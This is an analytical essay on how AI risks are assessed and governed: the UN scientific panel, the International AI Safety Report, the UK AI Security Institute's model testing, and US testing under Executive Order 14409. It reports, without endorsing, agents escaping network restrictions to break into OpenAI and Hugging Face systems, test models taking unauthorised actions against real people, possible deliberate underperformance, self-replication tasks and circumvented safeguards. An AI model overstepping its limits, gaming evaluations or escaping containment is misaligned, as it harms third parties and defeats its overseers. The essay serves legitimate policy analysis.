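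The task of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is to document where scientists around the world agree and disagree. Its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) sets out the limits of its work. The panel produces a yearly report and shorter briefs, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. Its mandate excludes military AI. UN staff support the work, but the UN does not review or approve the findings. The panel cannot compel companies to give it information, because General Assembly resolutions do not bind them.

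Its first output, the *Preliminary Report*, appeared on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The report covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights and child safety, and the first full report will follow in 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Bengio's team had meanwhile narrowed its own scope, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to avoid duplicating the panel's work. The two bodies still overlap on the risks of the most capable models. They also share a chair and other people, including Teresa Ludermir, a Brazilian computer scientist who sits on the panel and advises Bengio's report.

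The American government has also distanced itself from the UN process. It was absent when the UN launched the Global Dialogue in 2025, although Microsoft and Meta took part, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*.

A third group, the World Internet Conference, has started its own yearly series and published readiness scores for 24 countries in November 2026. It agrees with the other two groups on some central points, treating criminal misuse as a present harm and the likelihood of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI as unknown. This agreement across political divides is useful to governments, though less so than if the groups were fully independent. Malcolm Murray of the French nonprofit SaferAI, for instance, led a chapter of Bengio's report and also contributed to the Chinese-led one.

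### How the climate panel differs

The usual model for such bodies is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988. It also reviews published research and avoids prescribing policy, but governments have much more influence over the result.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reports | Yearly since January 2025 | Yearly; the first is due in 2027 | Every five to seven years |
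| Shorter reports | Key Updates | Thematic briefs | Special reports |
| Role of governments | Nominate reviewers | Appoint the members through the General Assembly | Nominate authors, review drafts and approve the summary |
| Last word on the text | The writers and chair | The panel | Governments and authors together, for the summary |

Delegates from the IPCC's member governments go through its summary for policymakers line by line and must agree on every sentence. The scientists who wrote the report attend and can reject wording that the underlying chapters don't support. Critics complain that this process lets oil-producing countries weaken the text, but it also makes the findings harder for governments to dispute in later negotiations, because their own delegates approved them. Governments can't be held to the wording of Bengio's report in the same way. Still, approval constrains a government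 only as long as it accepts the constraint, and in January 2026 the United States announced that it was leaving the IPCC as well.

The IPCC is slow mainly because writing the chapters and taking them through several rounds of review takes years. The final session, where governments approve the text, usually takes a week or two. A yearly AI report could therefore, in principle, include a page or two of findings approved by governments, while the scientists kept control of the rest. But the United States and China would have to agree on the wording, which seems unlikely while the United States declines to support even a text that commits it to nothing.

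The greater difference is in the science. Researchers calculated in the 1890s that carbon dioxide would warm the planet and have measured its concentration continuously since 1958. The IPCC can therefore assign probabilities to its terms, so that "very likely" means at least 90 per cent. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting a model's behaviour from its training. The models they study also change within months, belong largely to private companies and can sometimes detect that they are being tested. If Bengio's team adopted the IPCC's scale today, many of the numbers would probably be guesses.

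### Whether a yearly report can stay current

Bengio has conceded that a yearly report is too slow. In October 2025, he wrote in the first Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* that important changes could occur within months or even weeks (Bengio, 2025). The accompanying essay, Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, gives the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. These models were recent and their implications uncertain when the first edition appeared in January 2025, but millions of people were using them daily by October.

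The problem gets worse as each edition ages. If the third edition appears in February 2027, governments will by then be relying on evidence that is 14 months old. The UN panel estimated in July that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, as The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026) reported. At those rates, complexity would grow 4-fold to 11-fold in 14 months. METR more recently estimated that the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, which implies about 15-fold growth over the same period.

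One finding about cyberattacks became dated well before that. In February, Bengio's team said that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without human help. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, the team's reasons were that agents issued irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had done and failed to recover from simple errors. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got past network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without a human directing the individual steps. The finding may have remained technically true, since one such episode doesn't prove that agents can do this reliably, but an official who was reassured by it in February would have been badly prepared for these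 break-ins.

Shorter updates can reduce this delay. The first edition had two, both in the autumn of 2025, the first on capabilities and the second on safeguards. If an update on capabilities came every four months, with two months between the last evidence and publication, readers would never have to rely on evidence more than six months old. At METR's rate, task lengths would grow about threefold in that time instead of 15-fold. But Bengio's team did not keep to such a schedule. The first update came nine months after the first edition, and the team appears not to have issued one for the 2026 edition by early December.

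The UN panel instead published a brief on the summer's events on 21 September, about two months after they ended, as an "advance unedited version". The panel could publish quickly because the brief dealt with one incident and needed no government's approval. The brief also defines loss of control more broadly than Bengio's report does. The report's February edition defines it as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, and concluded that current systems lacked the abilities for that. The panel's definition requires only that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. The summer's incident falls short of the first definition, since people did stop the agents, but comes much closer to the second. Because the definitions differ, a government that read only the two headlines could overestimate how much the danger had grown in the seven months between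 them.

Faster publication does more to keep readers current on AI capabilities than on harms. A new model's test scores are available on the day of its release, but it may take years to learn how many people lose money to AI-written scams. Bengio and colleagues note that systematic data on such crimes remain scarce, which is one cause of the evidence dilemma. Until more data are collected, monthly updates would add little about these harms.

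### Evidence that companies hold

The International AI Safety Report reviews existing research and does not include its own tests of models, so it depends on what others publish. For the newest models, that information comes largely from the developers. The report marks references that come mainly from AI companies with an asterisk. In its list of example language models, 11 of the 12 sources have one, and the exception is the source for Apertus, which Swiss public institutions built. The report acknowledges that developers have reasons to keep important information to themselves. Company reviewers can correct mistakes about their own models, but the writers have no independent way to find out what a reviewer has left out.

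The September brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, had somewhat better evidence. According to its web page, it drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an investigation by METR and wider research. METR's work provided an outside check on the companies' accounts. But the panel could examine this incident only because it had become public, and the brief points out that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to notice every pattern. The brief does not estimate how likely people are to lose control of more capable agents, or when that might happen.

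Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) dispute the panel's interpretation of this evidence in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed such a panel in 2024. The three argue that the agents did what anyone should expect of a system with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weakly enforced rules, so the company that set it up that way is at fault. They also object to passages that treat the agents' written messages as a record of real motives, such as one about agents that "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the group. They would rather hold companies liable for the damage, an approach that doesn't depend on disputed claims about catastrophe.

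The criticism is partly unfair. The panel's press release gives the neglect of basic cybersecurity as the immediate lesson, and the brief traces the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices". The brief also discusses liability, including how hard it is to prove what caused a harm and to make one firm pay for a very large loss. But Tucker and colleagues are right that a body can influence policy without recommending any. Ministers will tend to look for technical remedies if they read mostly about the goals of agents, and to the courts if they read mostly about a company's negligence. Both views call for the same evidence, because a court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care would need the internal records that the scientists lack.

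### From findings to law

The report's influence on law is hard to trace, because it makes no recommendations and people with opposite aims can cite the same finding. The clearest link is to California, whose 2025 expert report on frontier AI cited the first edition and then informed the state's law. Elsewhere, the international report has mainly shaped other documents. Scientists who met in Singapore in 2025 used it as the starting point for a list of research priorities. Xavier based the scheme of automatic triggers for public bodies on the second edition.

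The IPCC has had a more direct effect where a national body had to turn its findings into advice. In 2018 it published a special report on warming of 1.5°C. The British government then asked its statutory advisers, the Climate Change Committee, whether the country's emissions target was still adequate. The committee recommended net zero emissions by 2050, and Parliament made that target law in June 2019, eight months after the special report. Most of the 29 countries that back Bengio's report have no comparable committee for AI, one that has a legal duty to advise the government and whose advice the government must answer.

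## The UK AI Security Institute

The British government helps to run the *International AI Safety Report*, which involves no model testing of its own. The government also employs scientists at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) to test models. By the end of 2025, UK AISI had tested more than 30 of the most capable models, some before their public release. It has expertise, money and computing power that most governments lack, but no legal authority over the companies whose models it tests.

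### From taskforce to institute

The institute began as a taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. By September the taskforce had recruited an advisory board that included Bengio and professors from Oxford and Cambridge, according to the institute's own timeline. The government turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit. It was testing unreleased models by February 2024. Late that year, it and its American counterpart jointly examined Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

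The AI Security Institute says it has a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of national public computing resources, which it shares with other researchers.

Pay is the usual obstacle to hiring such people. In 2025 the institute advertised research jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, and about half of the top figure was a technical skills allowance added to a civil service salary. Companies pay more, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with bringing top technical talent into government. One attraction may be the chance to work on unreleased models from several rival companies, which no single company can offer. Several of the institute's senior staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have much of the expertise, but hiring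 from them gives critics a reason to worry about industry capture.

### How a test works

Developers voluntarily give the institute access to their models. Some have signed partnership agreements, including Google DeepMind in December 2025 and Microsoft in May 2026. In return, a developer gets free testing by specialists who work closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security. The developer can also tell customers and legislators that a government has examined its model.

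The institute cannot demand a model for testing, so the developer has to offer one. This cooperation let the institute test two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their cyber safeguards off, which an ordinary customer cannot arrange. With the safeguards on, a model might refuse to attack a network, and the testers would learn little about whether it could.

The testers then put the model in a cyber range, a network of computers that imitates a real target. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, the hardest range the institute has built. It has stronger security controls than an earlier range, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The model has to find its own route and follow it without human help.

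GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts at the exercise, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Twelve successes out of 12 imply, with 95 per cent confidence, that GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed on this network at least 78 per cent of the time. Its success rate against real companies could be lower, because nobody was defending the simulated network and a set-up error gave the model a head start.

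The institute also shares its findings with developers, national security officials and foreign partners. The UK government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025) explains that developers use the findings to strengthen safeguards and make decisions about release. The developer still decides whether to release a model. After the Zero Energy tests, the NCSC urged organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

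### The first Frontier AI Trends Report

In December 2025 the AI Security Institute published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first overview of two years of testing. The report covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. For most results, testers ran each task ten times on each model.

| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks suited to a person with under a year's experience | Under 9% success, late 2023 | 50% |
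| Software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% success, late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Simplified steps towards self-replication | Under 5% success, early 2023 | Over 60% |
| Open-ended biology questions, compared with people with PhDs | 40% below their score, 2022 | Up to 60% above |

In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete any expert-level cyber tasks, which normally require more than ten years' experience. It estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. Models were much worse at linking several steps into one attack. The institute published results for the first three stages of a nine-stage cyber range. Models increasingly completed the easiest of the three, but seldom the other two.

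The biology and chemistry tests began with two sets of more than 280 questions each, on subjects such as planning experiments and laboratory technique. People with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. Answering questions is easier than running an experiment, so the institute also asked models to write laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions that scientists follow. A second model graded each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 meant something essential was missing. Staff checked a selection of the protocols in a laboratory. Models first wrote workable protocols in late 2024.

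The institute's most useful result for judging misuse came from comparing two groups of non-experts who had to write a protocol for recovering a virus. One group could use frontier models, while the other had only the internet. The odds of writing a workable protocol were 4.7 times as high in the first group, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. Odds differ from probability, so if 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54 per cent of the other group would have. The 2023 classroom exercise at MIT had no such comparison group, so lawmakers could not tell how much the chatbots had added. The institute's result covers only writing a protocol, not carrying it out. The institute also reported that novices had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, but it had not yet published the details.

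The institute's autonomy tests included 11 tasks that a model would need to master to copy itself across the internet, such as buying computing power or passing a bank's identity checks. Two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing a copy and keeping it running, and the institute thought they would probably fail in real conditions.

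The institute had not seen a model try to copy itself, or deliberately do badly in a test, without being prompted to. But it may have missed cases of deliberate underperformance, because models could hide their abilities when told to, and the institute's methods for detecting this became less accurate as tasks became harder.

The institute's experts found ways around the safeguards of every system they tested. This had become much harder for some kinds of request, with one model taking about 40 times as much expert effort as another released six months earlier. Protection varied widely between developers and types of misuse, and depended mostly on how much work the developer put in. More capable models were not reliably better protected. Open-weight models were the hardest to protect because users can remove the safeguards.

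### New results in 2026

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute cut its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks to 4.7 months, from the eight months it had estimated only a few months earlier. The new figure tracks the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. At the new rate, task lengths would grow nearly sixfold in a year, compared with almost threefold at the old one. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than even the new trend predicted. They were also starting to become too capable for the tests, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

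The cyber ranges show the same change. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, poorly defended company. By December, the two Astra models had solved Zero Energy. In the results published a year earlier, models had rarely got past the first stage of a range.

The tests behind the revised estimate probably understate what models can do, because they limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the words and word fragments a model processes. In work with the security company Irregular, the AI Security Institute found that recent models can make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers usually allow, and solve tasks that no model had solved before. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reported the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive",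 which is a serious concern for countries with smaller testing bodies.

Open-weight models are also catching up with closed ones. The AI Security Institute estimated in 2026 that the best of them trailed by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September. If the gap holds, an open-weight model with similar cyber ability could be released between January and April 2027. Anyone could download it, and its safeguards would be easy to remove. Defenders therefore have only a few months to prepare after the institute finds a dangerous ability in a closed model.

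The institute also had trouble containing the models it tested. In July 2026, models in its cyber tests took unauthorised actions against real people, and the institute has since strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its tests, according to the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

### A joint study of persuasion

In June 2026 researchers from UK AISI and the University of Oxford published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study of whether AI can change people's minds better than skilled humans can. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis after seeing the data.

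The human persuaders included ordinary people, professional canvassers, debaters from world championships and the winners of a four-round online persuasion contest. AI was reliably more persuasive, even though the experts could choose their issues, do research beforehand and practise for hours, and competed for bonuses of £1,000.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers gave the experts a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their record and see what the AI would have said at important moments. The experts still lost, but they matched the AI when the researchers made it reply at human speed and with messages of human length. This suggests that much of the AI's advantage came from supplying more information faster, which a legislator could not have learned from a simple contest between people and machines.

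The study is stronger evidence than a company's test of its own product or a small academic experiment, because a state institute can pay for thousands of conversations and outside researchers can examine a published design. Such research can also use models already on sale, so a developer has less power to prevent it. But the experiments covered only text conversations, and people who agreed to take part may be more attentive than voters who come across a chatbot online.

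### When access stopped

Critics had long pointed out that a developer could refuse to take part. In early September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to selected American organisations without submitting it to UK AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute was still working closely with companies, including Anthropic.

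The larger threat came later that month, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had tested them. An American official said the US wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came just after the launch of Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

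The Trump administration reversed its position in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cites the Telegraph. The interruption had lasted 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer assume it will get early access.

A legal power to demand models would only partly solve this. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, which would work on a developer that wanted British customers but disliked inspection. The condition would have done little about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain. If the US government forbade an American company to share a model that Britain required it to hand over, the company would probably disobey Britain.

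Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather make the institute useful in ways that depend less on early access. It could help private British testing firms become trusted suppliers, for example, and study how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. Testers in several countries already use Inspect, the institute's free software for running evaluations. This seems a sensible way to limit the damage from another interruption, but without early access the government would still learn about a dangerous model at the same time as the criminals who wanted to use it.

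### No power to stop a release

The institute cannot delay a release even when its tests go badly. Its experts got around the safeguards of every system they tested, and companies sold those systems anyway. Defenders such as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release through cooperation. A developer might also share less with an inspector who could block its product.

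The limits of testing are also a good scientific reason for caution. Tests cannot show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so official approval before every release would imply more than the institute could know. A narrower power to delay a release after a clearly dangerous result would avoid this problem. At present, if a developer disagrees with the institute about such a result, the developer's view prevails.

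### Confidential results

For its first two years, the institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The Trends Report was meant to inform the public as well, but it does not compare developers and omits details of the most dangerous tasks to prevent misuse.

Secrecy about those details is easy to defend, because a published test for weapons knowledge could serve as a guide. It is less clear why the institute should hide which companies have weak safeguards. Naming a company would help attackers only until the company fixed the fault. The institute may instead withhold names to keep its voluntary access, since companies have less reason to invite a tester who might embarrass them. It became more open in 2026, when it published cyber test results for named models and a report on its own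 July incident.

### From safety to security

When the government renamed the institute in 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics saw this as abandoning people AI already harms, such as job applicants rejected by a biased system. Supporters replied that security had always been central to the institute's work, according to Improve the News's *UK: AI Safety Institute Becomes AI Security Institute*.

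The institute's later work partly supports both sides. It still studies whether people could lose control of AI, and its research on persuasion and emotional dependence on chatbots goes well beyond security in the usual sense. But the critics were right about bias, which is not among the risks the Trends Report sets out to test. Other British regulators can act against discrimination, but none has a comparable team of AI researchers.

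### The promised law

Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November 2026 that the institute still had no legal power to compel access. The government has preferred to let existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields. That can work for a medical device or a bank's lending software, but it leaves no regulator in charge of a general-purpose model before its release.

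In October 2026 the government announced AI security measures that included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). On 4 December the chair of Parliament's technology committee still called for urgent regulation after warnings about AI and encryption, as *Urgent Regulation Needed Over AI Threat To Encryption, Says Tech Committee Chair* (PoliticsHome, 2026) reported. A bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would go much further and ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain, but it is a private member's bill, and few of those become law without the government's support.

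## Testing models before release in the United States

Most of the leading developers are American, so the US government has legal authority over them that Britain lacks, but it has given almost none of that authority to the scientists who test models. Its testing centre, a small unit of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, has relied on companies' voluntary participation since 2023. In June 2026 an executive order gave security agencies the lead in judging the most capable models, though participation was still voluntary. Ten days later the administration imposed export controls on two new models, and their developer had to withdraw them from every customer.

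### A centre with three names

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, during the Bletchley Park summit. NIST (2024) introduced the institute's leadership team the following April, and NIST's director said the team would help establish the "measurement science" behind safe and trustworthy AI. President Trump rescinded Biden's main executive order on AI the day he returned to office in January 2025, but kept the institute.

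In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The centre continued to test models for risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also became responsible for guarding American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, a role in tension with judging whether those companies' products are safe.

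In September 2026 Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). CAISI was then renamed for the second time, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though the change had little to do with the centre's work.

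### What the agreements provide

The centre cannot require developers to give it access to their models, so it relies on agreements with them. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. These agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not provide for public reporting of the tests and did not cover other leading developers. The centre later renegotiated both agreements to fit the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

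NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes how the testing works. As in Britain, developers often hand over versions of a model with weaker safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part through a joint taskforce, and some tests can run on classified systems. The centre can keep testing a model after release. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

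But a developer does not have to act on the results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre. The public also has little chance to learn what the companies agreed to. Courtney Rozen of Reuters reported that the Commerce Department removed the May announcement from its website within a week, and Transformer found no explanation for the removal.

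Some evidence suggests that the centre contributes less than its British counterpart. Developers publish a document with each major model that describes its risks and tests. Transformer found that the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 listed several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is a rough measure because CAISI works partly on classified systems and may report its findings privately. Transformer also describes the centre's staff as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI.

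### The centre's condition in November 2026

By the autumn the centre was short of money, leadership and independence. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of 8 November carried by ABC News, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. Transformer had earlier put the centre's budget at about $15 million and UK AISI's at almost six times that. The figures are compatible because Transformer's includes a loan from a federal technology fund.

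| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The yearly sum from Congress |
| About $15 million | The same sum plus half of a $10 million loan spread over two years |
| $20 million | The sum in the AI Security and Innovation Act, a House bill |
| $100 million | The sum in a draft of the Great American AI Act |

House rules would not let the bill's supporters propose more than the $20 million. UK AISI has warned about the cost of the most informative tests, so even the larger of the two current figures is small for the work.

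The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, then replaced Burns within days. The department said it had decided to go in another direction, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). Transformer reports the White House stepped in, partly out of dislike of Anthropic. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The head of NIST has also been the centre's acting director since then.

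In June, administration officials told the centre to pause public reports of its tests while agencies carried out the new executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relies on the Wall Street Journal, names the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. In July, NIST still published a joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. By November, the Associated Press reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

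Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House that open findings help other researchers, and that the centre had warned American businesses about security flaws by publishing its tests of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In August Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked why the centre no longer reported on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In its own action plan, the administration had told the centre to study them.

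Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The hopeful reading is partly right, because good test results are of little use if no one with power reads them. Transformer found that the centre played only a peripheral part in the decisions that summer to restrict models from Anthropic and OpenAI, although its parent department formally took the decision on Anthropic. But the arrangement is informal, so it gives the centre no right to be heard. As long as the centre publishes nothing, outsiders also cannot compare its findings with the White House's response. Publishing the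 reports would make the fear of political interference easier to dismiss.

The centre exists at the discretion of the administration. The AI Security and Innovation Act would establish it in law and commission a study of moving it out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered the Departments of Energy, War or State, partly because NIST is in the Commerce Department, whose role of promoting economic growth can conflict with testing models. Moving the centre would remove that conflict, but the Department of War would have a conflict of its own because it is a large buyer of AI.

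### A chemistry test made with industry

DualChem, a benchmark published in October 2026, shows how the centre can do more by working with a company. Scale AI, which builds tests and data for AI developers and governments, made it with the centre under a research agreement announced in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of the risks, while Scale supplied the capacity to build a high-quality test.

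DualChem contains 600 ambiguous questions, such as how to carry out a synthesis that could lead to a useful or dangerous material. Earlier chemistry benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests. Experts chose the questions for DualChem, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train their models on the answers.

Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They were generally right about half the time, and the best about 67 per cent of the time. More worryingly, the models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question's potential for misuse was, and they usually answered even when they recognised that potential. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when a question carried a high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern.

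These results show that safeguards relying on the model to recognize danger could fail on ambiguous requests. They provide less evidence about how much a model helps a novice, which Scale also wanted to study. Measuring that requires a comparison with people working without a model, like the one UK AISI made for virus protocols.

The arrangement gave a centre with $10 million a year a test it might not have been able to build alone. It also makes the government dependent on a company with interests in the field. Scale sells testing to governments and companies, and Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49 per cent of it in 2025. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, says the government must analyse the results and make the policy decisions. That division is sensible as long as the centre keeps enough experts to find faults in a test someone else built.

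### How Executive Order 14409 works

In the spring of 2026 the administration grew more worried about what models could do to computer networks. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) attributes the change to Anthropic's Mythos, which was very good at finding software vulnerabilities, and to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Trump responded with an executive order, signed on 2 June and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Anthropic, whose model had caused much of the alarm, says it worked closely with the government for ten weeks as officials developed the approach.

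The process begins with a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 60 days to lead its development. The NSA, part of the Department of War, protects American systems and spies on foreign ones, and CISA helps protect civilian networks. The benchmark covers only skill in cyber operations, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the scheme.

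The agencies then set a threshold on the benchmark. A model that reaches it is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. A developer can ask for a decision while the model is in development. The order doesn't give the threshold or define the term further.

Next, the developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The order counts back from that release, though some news reports described the period as 30 days before public release. If a developer handed over a model on 1 March and allowed the full period, trusted partners could have it on 31 March and the public later. The order does not set how long partners should have the model before the public does.

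The partners are meant to use that time for defence. A model that can find a flaw in a hospital's software can help the hospital fix the flaw before criminals exploit it. The government and the developer choose the partners together, aiming to protect critical infrastructure. The order also directs agencies to help operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate.

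The last part is a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the Treasury had 30 days to form with other agencies and willing companies. Its staff would coordinate the search so that several banks did not each pay to scan the same payment software. They would confirm that each reported flaw was real, decide which were most urgent, and help distribute the patches. Coordination is becoming more important because models can find flaws faster than programmers can fix them, and details of a flaw that leak before a patch exists can help an attacker.

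The design has some weaknesses. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive information about models and vulnerabilities could attract attackers once it is collected in federal systems. It also notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in the next budget. The NSA may also sometimes benefit when a flaw goes unfixed, because it can use the flaw to break into a foreign system.

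The testing centre, CAISI, has only a minor role in the order. Under the final version, the leading agencies must consult the commerce secretary "through the Director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology", words that were missing from an earlier draft. According to Gizmodo, some officials thought the order assigned a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. Involving the NSA makes sense because it knows far more than a standards agency about how hostile states attack networks, but there is less reason to limit the government's most experienced testers of AI models to being consulted.

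### From 90 days to 30

An earlier draft of the order reportedly gave the government 90 days with a model. Gizmodo does not report why the administration shortened the period, but its promise in the order's opening section not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" suggests a motive. *White House's President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security (2026)*, a factsheet on the order, likewise lists the rules the administration has removed and its efforts to protect developers from differing state laws.

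At METR's estimated rate, the length of tasks that the best models can finish grows by about 77 per cent in 90 days and about 21 per cent in 30. A developer that waited 90 days could therefore release a model well behind a rival's, particularly if the rival had not volunteered. Under the draft, defenders would also wait longer for the model if the 90 days likewise came before the partners' access.

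The shorter window limits what testers can learn, even though the tests themselves probably don't take long to run. GPT-6.2 Astra got through UK AISI's hardest cyber range in a few hours. Testers need more time when a model does something unexpected and they have to write new tests, or when they want to check whether a developer's fixes work. Thirty days may be enough for a model that resembles its predecessor, but it leaves little time to investigate unexpected behavior. The Congressional Research Service lists too short a review among the ways the scheme could fail.

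### The unpublished framework

The administration said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the testing metrics were also secret.

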